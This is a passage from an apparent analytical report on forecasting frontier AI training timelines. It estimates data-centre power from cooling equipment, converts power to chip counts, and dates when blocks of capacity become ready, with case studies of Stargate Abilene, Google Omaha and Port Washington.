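| IT overhead | Network switches and other equipment outside the servers | 1.14 |
| Server and IT overhead combined | Both of the above, for chips from other makers | 1.74 |

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. Companies usually publish a yearly average, which was 1.09 for Google in 2025. Epoch uses higher values because a site must have enough power for the hottest days, when it needs the most cooling. The value of 1.4 is the rounded average of two published figures, 1.44 and 1.35.

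If Epoch knows how many chips a site has, it calculates the IT power by rearranging the third formula. It trusts this estimate more than the cooling model's, but companies seldom disclose the number of chips.

### From cooling to power at Omaha

Epoch tests its cooling model on a building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. A satellite image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower.

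A permit lists the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat. The permitted capacity therefore works out to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, which is within 1% of the model's estimate.

The next step is to estimate IT power. Google's default peak PUE is 1.2, so the cooling overhead must be between 1 and 1.2, and the IT power between 175 and 210 MW. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* gives a rule of thumb that helps narrow this range. Cooling takes 60–80% of the electricity that doesn't go to IT equipment, and other uses, such as electrical losses and lighting, take the rest. With a PUE of 1.2, these other uses add 4–8% to the heat from the IT equipment. Dividing 210.5 MW by 1.04 to 1.08 gives an IT power of 195 to 202 MW.

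But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists only 79 MW of IT power for each building, about two-fifths of that. Neither the page nor Epoch's account of its method explains the difference. Google may have installed spare towers. The buildings in Council Bluffs also have seven towers each, and Epoch treated vapour from five of them as a sign of nearly full use. But even five towers of Omaha's size could remove 150 MW of heat, nearly twice the listed IT power.

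The generators at Council Bluffs suggest that the lower figure is closer to the truth. Epoch lists 79 MW for each building there too, and the third building has 34 backup generators. If Google wanted full backup for IT power and cooling, each generator would have to supply 2.8 MW for a building with 79 MW of IT power, but about 7 MW for one with 200 MW. Large diesel generators are commonly 2.8 MW, while 7 MW would be unusual.

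It is therefore safer to treat cooling capacity as an upper limit on IT power. If Epoch's 79 MW is right, a forecaster who put 200 MW into the third formula would overestimate the number of chips by a factor of 2.5.

### From power to chips

Stargate Abilene is a good test of the last two formulas, because Crusoe has disclosed that each building has 103 MW of IT power. The first building uses GB200 servers, whose chips draw up to 1.2 kilowatts each. Multiplying by 1.74 for the overheads gives 2.09 kilowatts per chip, so 103 MW is enough for about 49,000 chips. Each chip has an 8-bit peak of about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 2.5 H100e, for a total of about 125,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) gives 50,000 chips and 127,000 H100e.

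At most sites, Epoch has to guess the type of chip. It looks up which chips the owner was buying and assumes that they were deployed one quarter after they were sold. For a Google building that opened in the first quarter of 2026, it assumes a mix of two generations of Google's chips, the TPU v6e and TPU v7. Sometimes Epoch also has physical evidence. Two later buildings at Abilene have the same design as the first but slightly larger chillers, which suggested to Epoch that they contain the B300, a chip that draws more power.

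The type of chip can matter more than the power. Epoch gives every building at Omaha 79 MW, but very different amounts of compute:

| Omaha building | Opening | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 |
| 4 (projected) | January 2028 | 304,000 |
| 5 (projected) | July 2028 | 401,000 |

A forecaster who assumed that the third building had the same chips as the second would have underestimated its compute by more than half. Epoch's assumption of a one-quarter lag can lead it to overestimate a site's compute if the company stores new chips for longer than that or fills a new building with older ones.

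### How large the errors are

Epoch tries to find several sources for each site. For Abilene, it has six estimates of facility power, some from direct reports and others from Epoch's cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy. Dividing by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 105 MW of IT power per building. In September 2026, Oracle, which owns the chips, announced that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, or 103 MW each. This supports Epoch's choice, although Oracle may have used the same design figure as Crusoe.

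Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the unit. In practice, Epoch has found smaller errors. In two cases where it could find the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. Where it had another reference value, such as an estimate of IT power based on the number of chips, the model's output was between 77% and 118% of that value.

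These results probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch adjusted it using the same reference data after finding larger errors. The two best results also test only the cooling capacity. At Omaha, the permit confirms the 210.5 MW of cooling but not the 79 MW of IT power estimated from it.

Another Epoch analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site listed at 100 MW, the 80% range is about 71 to 140 MW. If the power estimate for cluster A in the first example were off by up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction, and its compute scaled with power, its 70-day run would take between 50 and 98 days. Errors in the assumed chip type or utilisation would add to this uncertainty.

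Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause much larger errors. When Epoch applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which pass air over sealed pipes without evaporating water, so they remove much less heat per fan.

The mistake was understandable because the fans are so large. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* describes 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 metres) wide, which is wider than those on Omaha's cooling towers. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) now gives the first building 369 MW of IT power. The original figure was too high by a factor of three to four, depending on whether it referred to facility or IT power.

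Epoch caught this error because the result was implausible. A similar error at a smaller building might not stand out. Some buildings don't fit the model at all, such as those of Amazon's standard design, which have no obvious external fans but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

### Who uses the site, and whether the plans still hold

Even a perfect estimate of a site's chips doesn't show which developer can use them. Epoch names a user for 71 of the 96 sites in its records and grades each attribution "confident", "likely" or "speculative". It grades OpenAI's use of Abilene "confident", OpenAI's use of Fairwater "likely", and Google DeepMind's use of Omaha "speculative". The equipment outside the Omaha site would look the same if Google had given the chips to its cloud customers instead. Contracts and company statements are better evidence, but they often leave out how much of a site each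 customer gets.

Future capacity is harder still to estimate, because a developer can change its plans after an analyst has made a forecast. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI had intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took the adjacent 900 MW site, so a forecaster relying on the original plan would have attributed that power to OpenAI instead of Microsoft. At Fairwater, images from May 2026 showed that Microsoft had regraded the land for a new layout with nine more buildings. Epoch now expects the finished site to have 4.5 million H100e, half a million fewer than it forecast in 2025.

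## Dating when each block of capacity becomes usable

The last item to arrive, plus the time needed to test everything together, sets a block's ready date:

**ready date = latest of (power, building and cooling, chips, network) + testing**

Finishing any item except the last one early doesn't make a site usable sooner. If a site's builders expect to finish in March but its grid connection won't arrive until December, paying the builders to finish in January gains nothing, and a slip to September doesn't delay the site. A forecaster should therefore work out which item will come last and spend most of their effort estimating its date.

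Power is often the last thing to arrive at large AI sites, but not always. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Delays Some Data Center Projects for OpenAI to 2028* (2025) cites unnamed people familiar with the work, who attribute delays of about a year mostly to shortages of labour and materials.

### How long each item takes

Before connecting a large customer, a grid operator studies whether the existing lines and substations can carry the extra load. Someone then has to build whatever is missing. The review *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives 18 to 36 months for building a data centre and 5 to 10 years for the grid work. It puts the time from planning to connection at 10 years in Amsterdam and Tokyo, 7 in Virginia, 5 in Atlanta, 2.5 in Dallas and 2 in Mumbai.

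A project's place in the queue is a poor guide to when it will be connected, because operators keep changing the rules. Britain, Germany and Texas used to serve applicants in order of arrival, but now favour projects that are ready to build. PJM, the grid operator whose region includes Virginia, wants to study large customers and new power stations in a single 12-month process. According to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*, PJM asked federal regulators to approve this in November 2026 and expects to open the first application window in late November 2027. Even if the regulators agree, the first applicants would probably not get their results until late 2028, and might then have to wait for new lines.

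Electrical equipment is also slow to arrive. Song and colleagues cite the International Energy Agency's finding that average lead times for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) allows about 36 months for a developer to install the main transformer and high-voltage circuit breaker. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) gives waiting lists of four to seven years for the gas turbines that power stations use.

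Chips usually take less time than any of these. Epoch AI assumes by default that chips are in use one quarter after they are sold, but that holds only if there is a powered building to put them in. Nadella's complaint shows that even Microsoft has sometimes lacked one.

| Item | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grid study and connection | 2.5 to 7 years in the US regions listed | Song and colleagues |
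| Main transformer and high-voltage breaker | About 3 years | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Substation steel | 3 to 12 months | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Power-station gas turbines | 4 to 7 years | Newkirk and colleagues |
| Building | 18 to 36 months | Song and colleagues |
| Interior, racks and network, after the roof | 150 days | Epoch AI |
| Chips, from sale to use | About 3 months | Epoch AI |

These periods start on different days and some overlap, so adding up the column would give a date that is far too late. A forecaster should count each period from the day the company applied for the connection, ordered the equipment or started building, which may be long before it announced the site.

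### From a finished roof to a working building

Satellite images show roofs but not the servers underneath, so Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete. This allows time to finish the interior, install the racks (cabinets full of servers) and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment isn't in place after 150 days, Epoch postpones the date until it has evidence of both.

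Epoch uses this default to estimate one of three milestones:

- **Start of construction** is the first visible land clearing or building work, according to satellite images or local permits.
- **First operation** is the first sign that the site is drawing power or running.
- **1 GW** is the earliest date on which the whole campus has at least a gigawatt of facility power.

First operation can come before the ready date, because a site may draw power while technicians are still testing the first few racks. Some companies call a site "operational" when it has power, and others when its computing clusters are online. The 1 GW milestone can overstate or understate the capacity available for computing. It refers to facility power, so the IT equipment has less than a gigawatt. But Epoch updates its records at irregular intervals, so a site may have reached 1.2 or 1.5 GW by the time Epoch records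 that it has passed 1 GW.

Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* includes some measured build times. Crusoe started building the first two buildings at Abilene in September 2024 and announced 12 months later that they were operational, which was faster than any other project Cleanview had measured. It started the next two in March 2025 and planned to finish them in a year, but they still weren't online in June 2026. That was at least 15 months after the start and more than two months after Epoch had described them as looking complete.

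Nvidia, which supplied the chips, announced in 2024 that it and xAI had built Colossus 1 in 122 days, about a third of the time Crusoe needed for its first two buildings. xAI avoided the two slowest steps by moving into an existing factory and bringing in gas turbines to make up for the limited grid supply. The 122-day figure is therefore a useful guide only for a site that has both an empty building and its own source of power.

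Nvidia also reported that training at Colossus 1 began 19 days after the first rack arrived. That is a useful lower limit for installation and testing, but some of the 100,000 chips may not have been working by then. Before starting a long job, operators normally run new machines at full load for a while to find the faulty ones, which is called burn-in. Epoch's 150 days covers installation, so a forecaster who uses it needs to add only a short period for burn-in. If the racks are already in place but don't have power yet, a month is a reasonable assumption for all the testing.

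### Generating power on the site

A developer that can't wait for the grid can generate its own power. This usually costs more, but so does leaving chips idle.

Newkirk and colleagues compare the two costs across the continental United States. Their model has four ways to power a site: the grid, a gas plant with diesel backup, and two versions of solar panels with batteries. One solar version converts its power to alternating current (AC), as the grid does. The other keeps it as direct current (DC), which panels, batteries and chips all use anyway. The comparison has three steps:

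1. Work out how much power a training site would need in each hour of the year, given the local climate.
2. Find the cheapest design of each type that can meet this need with the same reliability.
3. Add the value of the computing that the developer would lose while waiting for that type of power.

The DC version is 18% cheaper than the AC version on average, a saving of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. This implies a cost of roughly 41 cents, so it is rarely the cheapest option on energy cost alone. But it is quick to build, and when the model includes the value of lost computing, it is the cheapest of the four options in 85% of locations.

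A rough calculation shows how starting sooner can be worth such a high price. In the model, a server with eight H100s draws 7.3 kilowatts on average, so 100,000 chips draw about 91 MW. If on-site power cost 30 cents more per kilowatt-hour than grid power, it would add about $240 million a year. If each chip could earn $2 an hour, a year's delay would lose $1.75 billion in revenue, about seven times the extra annual energy cost. The 30-cent premium and the $2 rate are assumptions for illustration.

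The case for speed is weaker if the developer hasn't bought the chips yet or can use them at another site. The choice of technology also depends on the assumed construction times. If developers could get gas plants sooner, DC solar would be cheapest in only 55% of locations. So the study gives good reason to expect developers to pay for speed, but it's less useful for predicting what they will buy. OpenAI's partners have mostly bought gas equipment. Cleanview reports that Vantage ordered more than 670 engines, totaling 2.58 GW, for a site in Shackelford County, Texas.

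On-site generation can also cover the years before a grid connection arrives. Ghosh and colleagues propose building a site in three phases:

| Time from the start | What the developer installs | Source of power |
|---|---|---|
| About 24 months | First buildings, gas turbines or engines, batteries, a medium-voltage substation | On-site only |
| About 36 months | Main transformer and high-voltage breaker, which engineers then test | On-site only |
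| 48 to 60 months | The grid connection and more buildings | Grid, with a smaller gas fleet as backup |

If the chips and buildings are ready, this plan brings the first block into use two to three years before the grid connection. The batteries provide stability as well as backup. Thousands of chips in a training run start and stop work together, so their power use can swing within milliseconds, and a small power plant can't follow such swings as easily as a large grid can. Ghosh and colleagues simulated the electrical system in detail and found that gas generators could supply the site reliably if the batteries helped hold the voltage and frequency steady. Because this is a design and a simulation, the 24 months is a target rather than a measured build time.

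Permits can delay on-site power too. At Project Jupiter, a Stargate site in New Mexico, the state's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline in March 2026. The developers have replaced their planned gas turbines with fuel cells, which generate electricity from gas without burning it. This change required an updated application, and a new public review opened in June, according to Oracle's *Public Review Opens for Updated Project Jupiter Power Plan* (2026). At Nebius's New Jersey campus, the developers secured 400 MW of engines, but opponents have repeatedly blocked the air permit. If the project doesn't qualify for a "minor" pollution permit, Cleanview expects a "major" one to take years.

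A forecaster should therefore estimate a separate date for a power plant. An equipment order shows that the developer is serious about building it, but the plant also needs an air permit and a fuel supply.

### Smaller and more flexible grid connections

Developers can also connect sooner by asking for less grid capacity. Butt, Fatima and Li (2026), in *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers*, calculate how far a developer could shrink its connection by adding solar panels and batteries and by delaying some of its computing. With a $100 million budget, a developer could shrink the connection by about 6% for a data centre that runs at a nearly constant load, and by 13.3% for one whose load varies more over the day.

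Most of that 6% reduction is cheap. A $10 million budget achieves 4.43%, or 4.84% if the site can delay 5% of its work by an hour. Delaying work also cuts the battery capacity needed from 15.3 to 4.9 megawatt-hours. But the site still needs a connection for the other 94% of its power, so savings of this size are likely to change the ready date only if the local grid is just short of the capacity the site needs.

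A flexible connection can make a bigger difference. The grid operator connects the site before all the upgrades are finished, and in return the site uses less power when the grid is under strain. Operators in Alberta, Ireland, Britain and Texas already have such arrangements, according to Song and colleagues, and PJM proposed one in a November 2026 filing, to start in March 2027. Song and colleagues also cite an estimate that the US grid has room for 76 GW of new load, about a tenth of current peak demand, if the new customers accept cuts of 0.25%. A 100-day training run that lost 0.25% of its computing this way would take about six hours longer.

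The evidence that AI clusters can make such cuts comes from small trials. In *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026) ran a mix of jobs for five days on 96 Nvidia chips in London, while grid companies sent 22 requests to reduce power, some without warning. The cluster met every target. It cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds in a simulated emergency, and sustained cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours in other tests. High-priority jobs kept running at almost full speed because the software slowed or postponed less important ones.

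Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for Emerald AI, which makes the software. The cluster drew 130 kilowatts, one ten-thousandth of the power of a 1.3 GW campus. Unlike the jobs in the trial, a frontier pretraining run can occupy a whole site. If it does, there is no less important work to postpone, and a 30% cut would slow the run itself. That may still be worthwhile if the cuts are short and the site opens a year earlier.

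### Port Washington: the buildings are ahead of the power

Vantage is building a campus at Port Washington, Wisconsin, for Oracle, which will supply computing to OpenAI. The Daily Reporter (2025) described a plan for four buildings with close to a gigawatt of capacity, due for completion in 2028. The campus needs new high-voltage lines from American Transmission Company (ATC), which owns the transmission network in the eastern half of the state.

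ATC originally planned to serve the campus by December 2027. Its September 2025 application covered 90 to 107 miles of new and upgraded lines and four or five new substations, at a cost of $1.39 to $1.67 billion, according to the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *Ozaukee Co. Distribution Interconnection Project*. The commission, which regulates the state's utilities, declared the application complete in December 2025. It then had 180 days to decide, and its chair could extend the deadline by another 180 days.

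ATC then kept changing the plan. TechRadar's *‘A meaningful risk’* reports that ATC filed 564 more documents between January and July 2026, with new routes, temporary lines and updated costs. In July an administrative law judge ordered ATC to list every change, then found that it hadn't complied. The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *PSC Statement on Ozaukee County Distribution Interconnection Project* (2026) says the commissioners voted unanimously on 6 August to declare the application incomplete. ATC had to restart the process with a new application, although the commissioners hadn't rejected the project.

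ATC called its revisions routine, and its lawyers pointed out that the commission had approved a solar farm after larger and later changes. But the commission's chair blamed "unrealistic and unreasonable speed-to-power expectations" (Wisconsin Watch, 2026). *ATC restarts push for grid upgrades serving Port Washington data center* (Kiefer, 2026) reports that ATC had filed its revised application by 15 September. The schedule was tight because, as Kiefer explains in an earlier article, ATC had taken over some of the substations after arguing that it could finish them before the campus opened in early 2028, five years ahead of their original deadline.

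Construction of the campus continued meanwhile. Satellite images from September 2026 show two enclosed buildings, and workers are installing equipment in parts of them. If their roofs were finished by the end of that month, Epoch's default of 150 days would make them operational by the end of February 2027. But the default doesn't apply here, because the buildings won't have power by then.

The date when power becomes available depends on the state's review rules and ATC's schedule. Wisconsin law gives the commission 30 days to say whether an application is complete. In its *Ozaukee County Distribution Interconnection Project*, ATC expects construction to start 31 days after the written order and to take about 17 months. The table assumes that the commission takes all the time it is allowed, which seems likely because the original project needed a full environmental impact statement.

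| Step | Without an extension | With a 180-day extension |
|---|---|---|
| ATC files the new application | 15 September 2026 | 15 September 2026 |
| Commission declares it complete | 15 October 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
| Commission approves it | 13 April 2027 | 10 October 2027 |
| Construction starts | 14 May 2027 | 10 November 2027 |
| Full service begins | October 2028 | April 2029 |

TechRadar also gives April 2029 as the date for full service after a longer review. Both dates could slip further. The commission took about three months to accept ATC's original application as complete, and if it took that long again, full service would begin in December 2028 or June 2029. Some landowners also still oppose the alternate route. However, a lawyer for the opponents said in TMJ4's *'We won't stop fighting'* that the new preferred route follows existing lines almost everywhere, which may make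 approval easier.

Part of the campus could open sooner. Vantage has asked ATC about a partial supply of roughly 310 MW during 2027, and TechRadar expects the longer review to delay this until about June 2028, ten months before full service. If the gap is also ten months without an extension, partial service would begin around December 2027. Both dates imply that ATC could do the necessary work in about seven months. ATC's schedule doesn't give a separate date for partial service, so these dates are less certain than the date for full service.

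The full campus would need 1.3 GW of facility power for 902 MW of IT power. At the same ratio, 310 MW would support about 215 MW of IT power, slightly less than one of the four buildings would need if they are all the same size. With the chips in Abilene's first building, 215 MW would support about 260,000 H100e, compared with 1.1 million for the full campus. Newer chips would raise both H100e figures.

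The campus therefore needs several ready dates. The dates below leave out testing after the power arrives.

| Block | Building ready | Power available | Comes last |
|---|---|---|---|
| First enclosed building | By February 2027 | December 2027 to June 2028 | Power |
| Second enclosed building | By February 2027 | October 2028 to April 2029 | Power |
| Last two buildings | During 2028 | October 2028 to April 2029 | Probably power |

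The second building could stand idle for about two years after its interior is finished. It is less clear whether the last two buildings will also stand idle. If the commission doesn't extend its review and the builders finish in December 2028, power will reach those two before they are finished.

Company statements were a poor guide to these dates. Wisconsin Watch reported that in July 2026 the chief executive of WEC Energy, whose subsidiary will supply the campus, told investors the campus was on track to open as soon as late 2027. Early that month, the judge had already raised serious concerns about ATC's missing and changing information. A forecaster who read the regulator's files would have had reason to doubt the late-2027 date before the August vote.

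The forecast would also change if Vantage decided to generate power on site. An air permit application covering gas turbines, rather than only backup generators, would be a sign of this.

### Abilene: Crusoe built its own power plant

Crusoe planned its own gas plant at Abilene instead of waiting for the grid. Five months before OpenAI announced Stargate, Crusoe applied to Texas for a permit to build a 360 MW plant, and the state approved it six days later. Crusoe also avoided the waiting list for large turbines by ordering smaller ones derived from jet engines, ten in December 2024 and another 19 in June 2025.

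Saxena (2026), in *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink*, reports that Crusoe built a 300 MW power plant at its Abilene campus to supplement the limited grid supply while it waits for more. The plant and the grid together power the first 1.2 GW of the campus. The plant can supply at most a quarter of that, so the campus still depends heavily on the grid, unlike a fully "islanded" site, which is cut off from it.

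The approach worked for the first two buildings. Power was available when they were finished, and Crusoe had both running within a year. But The Information, as cited by Cleanview, reported that the site went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment. Losing three days in a month would reduce that month's computing by a tenth, even though the site had passed its ready date.

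On-site power was also expensive. Crusoe's chief executive has put the cost of its data centres at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants. Cleanview puts the usual cost of a building with power but no chips at $9 to $11 billion.

Cleanview doubts that the plant made Abilene faster overall, because Amazon's grid-powered campus in Indiana was the first to reach a gigawatt. Amazon began building at around the same time, finished its first 500 MW in June 2025 and passed 1 GW in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much. But this comparison doesn't show how quickly Abilene would have opened without the plant, because Amazon had a grid connection large enough for its campus, while Crusoe says it is still waiting for more capacity. Cleanview also doesn't show that power caused the delay to Abilene's third and fourth buildings. The Indiana campus is better evidence that a developer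 with early access to a large grid connection doesn't need its own power plant.

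## Adding up capacity to find the finish date

Once every block has a ready date, the forecaster adds up the compute that the blocks perform until the total reaches what the run needs:

**compute by date T = sum over blocks of (share × utilisation × peak FLOP/s × time since the ready date)**

The finish date is the first T at which this sum reaches the target. A block that isn't ready by T adds nothing. The share is the fraction of the block used for this run rather than for experiments or customers' requests. Time is in seconds. If the developer starts the run after a block's ready date, that block's time counts from the start of the run.

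A spreadsheet can do the sum. One H100e at peak speed performs 1.71 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a day (1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 seconds), so the steps are:

1. Make a row for each day and a column for each block.
2. In each cell, enter zero if the block isn't ready. Otherwise enter its H100e × share × utilisation × 1.71 × 10²⁰.
3. Add up each row, and keep a running total down the sheet.
4. Find the first row where the running total reaches the target.

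Using a separate row for each day allows the share and utilisation to change during the run, for instance when the developer moves chips over from experiments. A run with both pretraining and RL needs two running totals, with the RL total starting when the pretraining total reaches its target.

### A worked example

Suppose a run needs 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and uses the whole site at 35% utilisation. The site has 500,000 H100e on day 0 and gains another 500,000 on day 90. At this utilisation, the run needs 83.6 million H100e-days, where one H100e-day is one H100e working for a day.

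The first block provides 45 million H100e-days by day 90. The two blocks together then provide the remaining 38.6 million in another 39 days, so the run finishes on about day 129.

If the second block slips by 90 days, it doesn't open until day 180, so the first block completes the run alone on about day 167. If the whole site slips by 90 days, the finish also moves by 90 days, to day 219.

There is a shortcut if every block starts work before the run finishes:

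**finish date = average ready date, weighted by usable speed + compute needed ÷ total usable speed**

Here the average ready date is day 45, and the complete site would need 84 days for the whole run, which again gives day 129. Each day of delay in one block delays the finish by that block's fraction of the total speed, which is half a day in this example. Once the second block is 77 days late, the run finishes without it, so further delay doesn't change the finish date.

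### Abilene, building by building

Stargate Abilene opened in stages over more than a year, so it shows how much opening dates affect the finish date at a real site. The table uses the capacities and dates in Epoch AI's latest record of the campus, and assumes that all of the capacity is used for one training run at 35% utilisation.

| From | Buildings working | H100e | Days until the next stage | Total by the end of the stage, million H100e-days | Total FLOP |
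|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 127,000 | 89 | 11.3 | 0.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 255,000 | 150 | 49.6 | 3.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 509,000 | 110 | 105.5 | 6.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 764,000 | 52 | 145.3 | 8.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 1,019,000 | | | |

Multiplying the final capacity by the 401 days between the first and last dates would give 409 million H100e-days, 2.8 times the total in the table. Assuming the final capacity from the start also makes the finish date far too early. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP that started on 26 September 2025 would finish on 29 July 2026 if the forecaster adds up the blocks, but on 17 December 2025 at the final capacity, when only one building was working.

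The first building contributed little on its own. If the developer had waited for the second building and started on 24 December, the run would have finished on 20 August, only three weeks later.

Some of these dates are more certain than others. The September 2026 date is the date of an Oracle earnings call, so the fifth and sixth buildings may have been ready some weeks earlier. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings. Epoch compared how the eighth building looked in March with how the third looked at a similar stage, and assumed the eighth would take the same seven months to finish.

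Epoch has also corrected its dates. It first judged that the second building was probably working in September 2025, and later changed the date to December. In April 2026 it moved the opening of the third and fourth buildings from 1 April to late May, because a post by Oracle implied that only two buildings were running. The first correction delays the calculated finish of the 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP run by 22 days, and the second by 26. The May date is still an estimate, which Epoch made by allowing another month after Oracle's post. If the third and fourth buildings opened on 1 July instead, the run would finish in mid-August.

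These totals are upper limits for a single run at that utilisation. Epoch AI warns that a developer might not use a data centre as one training cluster, even if a network connects all its servers. OpenAI may have used much of Abilene for other work.

### Adding chips to a run in progress

The formula assumes that a new block can join a run that has already started. The simplest way to do this is to save a copy of the model, stop, and restart with more chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a restart at Meta took up to 10 minutes at that scale, even after engineers had worked hard to shorten it. Restarting several times an hour would seriously slow a run, but restarting two or three times in the whole run, each time a developer adds a building, would delay it very little.

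The training software still has to divide the work among more chips. The natural way to do this is data parallelism between buildings, with one or more copies of the model in each building. Meta's network suits this arrangement. Engineers can add buildings to the network over time, but messages between buildings take about 30 times as long as messages within a rack.

More copies usually mean larger batches, because each copy processes its own share of the data. The developer may then have to adjust the learning rate, which controls how far each batch moves the parameters. Very large batches bring diminishing returns, as with training across distant sites. The developer could instead divide the same batch among more chips, but the chips would then spend more of their time exchanging gradients, which would lower utilisation.

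A block can also join without a full restart. Salpekar and colleagues designed the following method for groups of chips that return after a failure, but it could in principle serve for new ones:

1. The joining group copies the current parameters from the working groups while they process a batch.
2. At the end of the batch, the working groups send their gradients and the joining group sends zeros.
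3. Every group applies the combined change. They now all have the same model, and the joining group takes a full part in the next batch.

In a test on 98,000 H100s, a group of 8,192 chips rejoined 11 others this way, which held up the run for about 100 seconds. Changing the number of groups didn't seem to harm the model. In smaller experiments with 256 chips, the researchers removed up to three groups at once. In the harshest tests they did this twice in every 11,000 batches, for 4,000 batches each time, and the finished models were about as good as those from uninterrupted runs. Reducing the learning rate while groups were missing smoothed out some fluctuations during training.

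Borrowing chips for short periods is harder. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this at Google with a 2-billion-parameter model in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). They compared ordinary data parallelism with independent "learners" that each train their own copy of the model and exchange parts of it with a central program in the background. Extra chips joined and left during the run, and were available for half of its total FLOP. The table gives the running time as a multiple of the time without extra chips. The second column shows the time if the extra chips joined without losses, as the accumulation formula assumes.

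| Extra chips | No losses | Data parallelism | Independent learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.90 | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 1.09 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| 300% | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The independent learners gained everything the formula predicts. With data parallelism, even doubling the chips made the run slightly slower. However, the test assumed the extra chips were at distant sites without reserved network capacity, and the system had to reorganise itself each time they joined or left. A second building on the same campus that joins only once should lose far less.

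New blocks often contain newer chips, as some at Abilene probably do. If every group has to wait for the slowest, the faster chips sit idle. Douillard and colleagues combined two generations of Google's chips, with the slowest learners 18% behind the fastest, and added random differences in speed. When the learners waited for each other, the system did useful work only 84% of the time. A short, flexible waiting period raised this to 100% with similar benchmark scores. The models were small, so a frontier developer may not be able to mix chips without any loss.

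A block can be smaller than a building. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy et al., 2026) reports that Google couldn't use a TPU v3 system until all 1,024 chips and their cables were in place and had passed their tests. Since the TPU v4, Google has used each rack of 64 chips as soon as it was ready.

If chips are installed in a building at a steady rate and used immediately, the forecaster can treat the whole building as ready at the midpoint of the installation period. At Abilene, Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, about three months before the first building was fully operational. If that building's chips had come into use steadily over 90 days, they would have added 5.7 million H100e-days, or 4% of the total by November 2026.

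### Losses after the ready date

The utilisation in the formula combines how fast the chips run while they are training with how much of the time they spend making progress. Engineers call the useful rate of progress "goodput". Jouppi and colleagues give the example of a system that spends 10% of its time recovering from failures, so its goodput is 90% of its normal speed. Some published utilisation figures already include this lost time, so a forecaster using them shouldn't subtract it again.

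The forecaster also has to use a utilisation measured against the 8-bit peak, which defines an H100e. In Meta's test, each H100 performed about 450 trillion operations a second while training. That is 23% of the 8-bit peak but 45% of the 16-bit peak, which is half as high. Applying a utilisation measured against the 16-bit peak to H100e would therefore overestimate the speed by a factor of two. At Meta's 23%, the example run would finish on day 172 instead of day 129, before counting any time lost to failures.

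The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* cites an internal memo that put xAI's utilisation at about 11% across some 500,000 chips. A researcher at a rival company called this very low, but said most of xAI's competitors also struggled to exceed 40%. The article attributes low utilisation partly to researchers training in bursts and using the chips less while they study the results. The 11% therefore seems to apply to a whole fleet, and is probably too low an estimate for one long run.

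Published figures for time lost to failures vary more with cluster size and recovery method than with the year. In the last column, the example run runs at 35% speed while training, and failures reduce its progress further.

| System | Useful time | Source | Example finishes on day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0, 2023 (history) | 97% | Jouppi and colleagues | 131 |
| Gemini 2.5, 2025, on several groups of 8,960 chips | 93% | Jouppi and colleagues | 135 |
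| Meta, 32,000 chips, 2026 | 95–97% | Salpekar and colleagues | 131–133 |
| Meta, 100,000 chips, restarting everything (calculated) | 44% | Salpekar and colleagues | 235 |
| Meta, 100,000 chips, restarting one group (calculated) | 80% | Salpekar and colleagues | 149 |

Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 chips. Each failure stops the whole run for 10 minutes, which leaves 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or the 44% above. With their new method, all 12 groups work for 8 of the 18 minutes, 11 groups work for another 7, and the whole run stops for the remaining 3.

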